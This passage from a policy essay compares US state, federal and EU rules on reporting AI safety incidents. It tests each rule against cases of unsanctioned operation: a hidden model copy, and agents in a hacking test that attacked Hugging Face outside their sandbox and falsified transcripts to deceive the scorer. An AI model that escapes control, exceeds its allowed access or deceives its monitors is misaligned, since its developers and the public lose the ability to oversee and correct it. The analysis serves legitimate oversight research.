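- carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade "the control of its frontier developer or user"

This definition therefore covers evading control only as a route to mass harm. The hidden copy evades its developer's control from day 1, but that alone doesn't meet the definition. If it later brought down one hospital's network and eight patients died, those deaths would still fall far below the threshold.

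The definition of a critical safety incident has lower thresholds. It covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, if death or bodily injury results
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury
- some cases in which a model deceives its developer

An incident involving model weights or loss of control qualifies if it causes even one injury, such as a broken arm. The ten-day copy doesn't qualify because it injured nobody. The law also doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer could argue that it hadn't lost control of a program that one engineer shut down within an hour.

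The rule on deception is the only one of the four that does not require harm to have occurred. It applies to a frontier model that meets every condition below.

| Words of the law | What they mean for a developer |
|---|---|
| "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" | Deceiving only a customer or another company doesn't count |
| "to subvert the controls or monitoring of its frontier developer" | A lie about something else doesn't count |
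| "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" | A test meant to provoke such deception doesn't count |
| "and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | The episode must be evidence that mass harm has become materially more likely |

This provision is the closest California comes to requiring reports of unsanctioned operation before harm occurs. It sets no minimum duration, so an agent that deceived its monitors for an hour could qualify. But of the two copies that went unnoticed for ten weeks, the one that disguised its activity as approved work might be reportable, while the one that ran openly on unmonitored computers would not be, however capable it was. Concealment may justify a more severe grade, but it is a poor test of whether a case should be reported to officials.

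The last condition is the hardest to apply. Suppose an episode of deception leads a company to raise its estimate of the yearly chance of mass harm from 0.1% to 0.2%. That doubles the risk but adds only 0.1 percentage points. The law doesn't specify whether the relative or the absolute increase matters, so a company that would rather not report could choose the absolute one, which sounds smaller.

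A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53's 24-hour reporting rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, and a loss of control doesn't count until it has injured someone. Suppose an escaped agent is about to disable a hospital's network. Unless the agent also deceived its developer, the emergency deadline doesn't apply until the first injury, though a responsible company would call the hospital anyway.

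Officials might also learn about the ten-day copy from a developer's risk summaries. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. Their published safety frameworks must also cover the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. A candid developer might mention a hidden copy in its summary, but the law doesn't require the summary to list unauthorized runs.

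Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services publishes only anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. Its first annual report is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

### New York's first version and its replacement

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) originally defined an incident much more broadly. It passed the state Senate by 58 votes to 1 and the Assembly by 119 to 22, according to the party-by-party vote counts in Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025), a detailed commentary by a supporter of the bill.

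The version that the legislature passed appears in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). It required developers to report any known case of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, brought about through certain weapons or through an AI system's autonomous criminal conduct. It also required them to report four kinds of event that might have harmed nobody:

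- a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user"
- the theft, misuse, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them
- the critical failure of a technical or administrative control
- unauthorized use of a model

An event of this kind was reportable only if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Without that condition, the list would have been far too broad, covering even an agent that added an unrequested joke to an email. Mowshowitz summarizes the two-part test as something going wrong with a company's safety protocols in a way that makes the company more worried about risk.

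This is close to grading unsanctioned operation by its expected harm. The ten-day copy would have met the first part of the test whichever model was running, and probably the second part too if the model was highly capable. A forgotten program that produced sales reports would not have met the second part. The test required neither concealment nor persistence, though either might have helped to show that the risk had increased.

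Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she opened negotiations with a proposal nearly identical to SB 53, and that legislators negotiated some stronger provisions back in. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

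The final text (New York State Senate, 2026) repeals the first version's rules and adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. It also cuts the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. It moves the start date from 90 days after the governor's signature to January 1, 2027.

New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists among the main differences from California. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. New York also gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to consider further reporting requirements. The office might use this power to ask about serious near misses, though a developer could object that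 the legislature deliberately left them out.

### Would the first version have covered the July attack?

Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, wrote in a post that Booth quotes that the version the legislature passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the final version, which he said "allows companies to hide events like this".

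The first half of his claim is probably right. Nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so they were acting autonomously in a way no user had requested. The failure of their network isolation was arguably also a critical failure of a technical control. The hardest condition to meet is increased risk of critical harm, which includes mass harm from autonomous crimes. An autonomous attack on a real company is good evidence that a model can and would commit such crimes, even though this attack caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

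OpenAI could have made two arguments against reporting, though neither is very strong. It could have said that the agents were taking a test of hacking ability, so their success at hacking revealed no new risk, but the test called for hacking inside a sandbox. It could also have pointed out that the law's first version excluded evaluation from its definition of "deploy", but the reporting rule covered each incident "affecting the frontier model" without mentioning deployment. The law also covered models developed or operating even partly in New York, and whether that applied here would be a question of fact.

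The timing matters more than Bores's post suggests. OpenAI understood on July 20 what its agents had done to Hugging Face, so a 72-hour deadline would have expired on July 23. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on July 21, even though no such deadline applied. So for the attack itself, the first version might have added only a short notice to the attorney general and the state's emergency services division.

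The earlier break-in at OpenAI is a better case for the first version, which would have taken effect in March, after its 90 days. By June 27, staff knew that agents had taken control of an internal service. If that was a critical failure of a control and gave evidence of increased risk, OpenAI would have had to report it by June 30, eleven days before agents began to compromise Hugging Face. Officials might not have known what to do with the report, but to write it, someone at OpenAI would have had to decide whether the event was serious.

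Bores's other point, that companies may now hide such events, is mostly right about New York. The state's final law wasn't in force in July 2026. Even if it had been, only its rule on deception might have applied, because the attack injured nobody, there is no public evidence that the weights left OpenAI, and the damage was far too small for a catastrophic risk to have materialized. The rule on deception was already in force in California.

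OpenAI may have had to report the attack under that rule. A regulator could argue that the agents that falsified their transcripts to fool the scorer were deceiving OpenAI's monitoring. The test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception, so the exception for evaluations might not apply. OpenAI could reply that cheating a test isn't the same as subverting oversight, and that the agents mostly defeated its controls by exploiting software flaws. California's reports are confidential, so the public can't check whether OpenAI filed one.

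California and New York require disclosure if loss of control or unauthorized access to weights injures even one person. They also require it if a model's deception shows increased catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, even if that harm never occurs. Booth wrote that disclosure is required only when an incident risks harm on that scale. This oversimplifies the rules, but it is a fair guide to cases where a model escapes, deceives nobody and does only financial damage.

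### Illinois follows California

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on July 6, 2026, two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, so the ten-day copy is not reportable in Illinois either. Developers must report an incident to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred.

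The audits could matter more for unsanctioned operation than the reporting rule does. From 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks and to assess their internal controls. An auditor who reads a company's records might find signs of a hidden copy of a model that staff had dismissed, although the law doesn't require auditors to look for one.

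### Two federal bills with broader definitions

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" is perhaps the broadest in any of these measures. It covers an AI system that breaks its operators' rules, "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", or subverts a shutdown mechanism. Only the last item in the definition, unpredictable behavior, has to be "harmful to humanity".

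The definition is so broad that it would cover both the hidden copy on day 1 and the shopping agent that made an unwanted purchase. The bill then defines an "adverse AI incident" to include loss of control, scheming, and attempts at either, so a copy that an access control blocked before it ran would also count. Scheming means deceiving the people who design or operate the system, for example by hiding its abilities, whether or not this increases any other risk.

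The bill would create a testing program in the Department of Energy to collect data on how likely a given AI system is to cause incidents, but it sets no deadline for reporting them. Before deploying an advanced system, developers would have to take part in the program and provide information on request, including their models' weights. Those who refused would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. A definition this broad would give officials too many trivial cases to handle under a reporting law, but it causes fewer problems in a testing program because testers can decide which results matter.

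The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would create a reporting duty much closer to the proposed endpoint. It takes most of its definition of a critical safety incident from SB 53 but drops the requirement of death or bodily injury. Any loss of control of a frontier model or unauthorized access to its weights would be reportable. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the four triggers would then require no harm, the exception being harm from a catastrophic risk. The commentary's other criticism is that the government would see a lot but could still act only on large events.

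Developers would have 72 hours to report once they had facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. They could be fined up to $1 million for each day a violation continued, so reporting 30 days late could cost up to $30 million.

The bill doesn't define loss of control either, and this matters much more without an injury requirement. A company could avoid reporting the ten-day copy by choosing the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* over Apollo Research's simpler one. The rule on weights might help, since an agent that starts a copy of itself without permission has presumably used the weights without authorization. But a company could argue that the agent already had access to them for its ordinary work.

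The attack probably didn't inspire the bill. The printed bill is dated July 22, 2026, the day after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, but Obernolte and Trahan had already released a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft also included incident reporting, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Obernolte's office presents the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would override state protections and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Developers would have to report more kinds of events, but an employee who saw a hidden, unsanctioned copy of a model that managers had ignored might have no safe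 way to report it.

Neither bill is law. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in January 2027.

### The EU's law and its voluntary code

The EU deals with harm and loss of control in separate documents. The AI Act, which is binding, defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The ten-day copy had none of these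 results, so its developer would have no serious incident to report.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. The Code's safety and security chapter lists loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. It describes this risk as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and OpenAI later used nearly the same wording in its governance framework. The Code names self-replication and deception among the possible sources of the risk. Signatories must assess the risk before anything goes wrong, but this assessment is separate from reporting an incident.

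Under the Code, a signatory has five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the exfiltration of a model's weights by people or by the model itself. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Self-exfiltration has a shorter deadline than a death, presumably because people may still be able to contain it.

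It's unclear how this fits with the Act, whose list of results doesn't include the loss of weights. A developer could argue that a voluntary code can't widen a legal definition, so an escape that has harmed nobody isn't a serious incident. Even on the broader reading, the deadline for reporting exfiltration wouldn't cover the hidden copy on day 1, because its weights never left the company's computers. Gomez and colleagues are therefore about right that the rules in the EU and California mostly apply only after harm. The main exceptions are the Code's deadline for reporting exfiltration and California's rule on deception.

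### For and against waiting for an injury

The best argument for a high threshold is that people can usually check whether it has been met. An injury, for example, leaves medical records. Deciding whether an event is "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" takes judgment, and under New York's first version a company that judged wrongly could have had to pay $10 million. This partly supports Hochul's objection about specificity. A large company's lawyers might tell it to report every unauthorized run to be safe, and officials could then miss the few reports of hidden copies among those of forgotten jobs.

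Some opponents also argued that reporting within 72 hours would distract a company from dealing with the incident. Mowshowitz finds this hard to believe, because the first version required only a date, a reason and a short plain statement, which could take two sentences. He is right that the report would be quick to write, but much of the work is deciding which events to report. A company that has just found an agent on its servers may not know within three days what the agent did. SB 53, New York's final law and the Illinois law sensibly let a developer amend its report later, so it can report before it has all the facts.

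A high threshold can also protect the quality of internal records, because employees may describe a near miss less frankly if their description could lead to a fine. Confidentiality reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a regulator can still read a confidential report.

Mackenzie Arnold of the legal think tank LawAI, however, told Booth that the bar for reporting is so high that "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported". That is a slight exaggeration, since one minor injury can be enough, but a model could run outside its developer's control for months without injuring anyone. SB 53's own findings strengthen the objection, because they describe incident reporting as a way to inform authorities promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A law that requires reports only after an injury is badly suited to finding emerging risks, whereas the EPA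 doesn't wait for injuries before it asks about a chemical leak.

The case against the injury requirement seems stronger, if a law replaces that requirement with something equally easy to check. The FRONTIER Act removes it but relies too heavily on an undefined term. A legislature could instead require a confidential report of any unauthorized run that passes the access filter, which officials could check against a company's records. Small fines for honest mistakes would give lawyers less reason to report everything. Less serious cases could go into the summaries that large developers already send to California every three months.

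### Clocks that start when a company finds out

Every reporting deadline in these measures depends on what the developer knows. If an engineer finds the hidden copy on day 10 and it qualifies as an incident, a 72-hour deadline falls on day 13 and a 15-day deadline on day 25. If nobody finds it, no deadline begins, even after it causes deaths on day 75, because the developer doesn't know that its model was involved. The EU Code's deadlines work the same way, even though they are meant to cover disruption at places like hospitals.

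A report's due date can depend heavily on what starts the reporting period. California gives developers 15 days from when they discover an incident. If OpenAI discovered one only when it understood the whole July attack, its report was due on August 4. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour period can start as soon as a developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. If the June 27 alert provided those facts, the report would have been due on June 30, five weeks earlier. Both dates assume that the events qualified as incidents, which is doubtful under the definition the three states share.

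These laws also don't specify whose knowledge counts as the developer's. The on-call staff knew about the June break-in, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand how significant the agents' communication was. A company might claim that it didn't know until someone told a senior person. If regulators accepted that, slow internal communication would give the company extra time. It makes more sense to count the deadline from when the staff responsible for handling alerts have the facts.

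A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does less harm when the law also requires companies to look for unauthorized copies. None of the state laws sets a minimum standard for finding them, but all three require large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they identify critical safety incidents. If a company commits in its framework to checking every running program nightly, skipping a check breaks the law even if there was nothing to find. But a company can still comply while finding very little if it commits to only minimal checks.

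The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed organizations to assess their monitoring, including for models they use only internally. These organizations could test whether the monitoring detects planted copies of a model, which could produce evidence about undetected cases that reporting deadlines cannot provide.

The table below compares the measures. The concealment column covers only whether an event counts as an incident, though concealment may also affect how severe a regulator judges the event to be.

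| Measure and status | Does unsanctioned operation count without harm? | Does concealment matter? | When does the reporting clock start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Only if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk | Yes | Discovery of the incident: 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life or of serious injury |
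| New York RAISE Act, first version, replaced in March 2026 | Yes, if it gives evidence of increased risk of critical harm | Only as evidence of risk | Knowledge or reasonable belief: 72 hours |
| New York RAISE Act, final version, in force from January 2027 | Same as California | Yes | Determination or reasonable belief: 72 hours, or 24 hours after discovery of an imminent danger |
| Illinois SB 315, in force from January 2027 | Same as California | Yes | Reasonable belief: 72 hours, or 24 hours after discovery of an imminent danger |
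| AI Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill | Yes, including attempts | Scheming counts separately, but loss of control counts without it | No reporting clock |
| FRONTIER Act, a House bill | Yes, if it amounts to loss of control or unauthorized access to weights | Only under the rule on deception | Reasonable belief: 72 hours, or 24 hours after discovery of an imminent danger |
| EU AI Act, binding on these developers since August 2025 | No | No | No fixed number of days for general-purpose models: "without undue delay" |
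| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Self-exfiltration has its own deadline, but an internal copy doesn't | Not for reporting | Awareness of the model's involvement: 2 to 15 days, and 5 for self-exfiltration |
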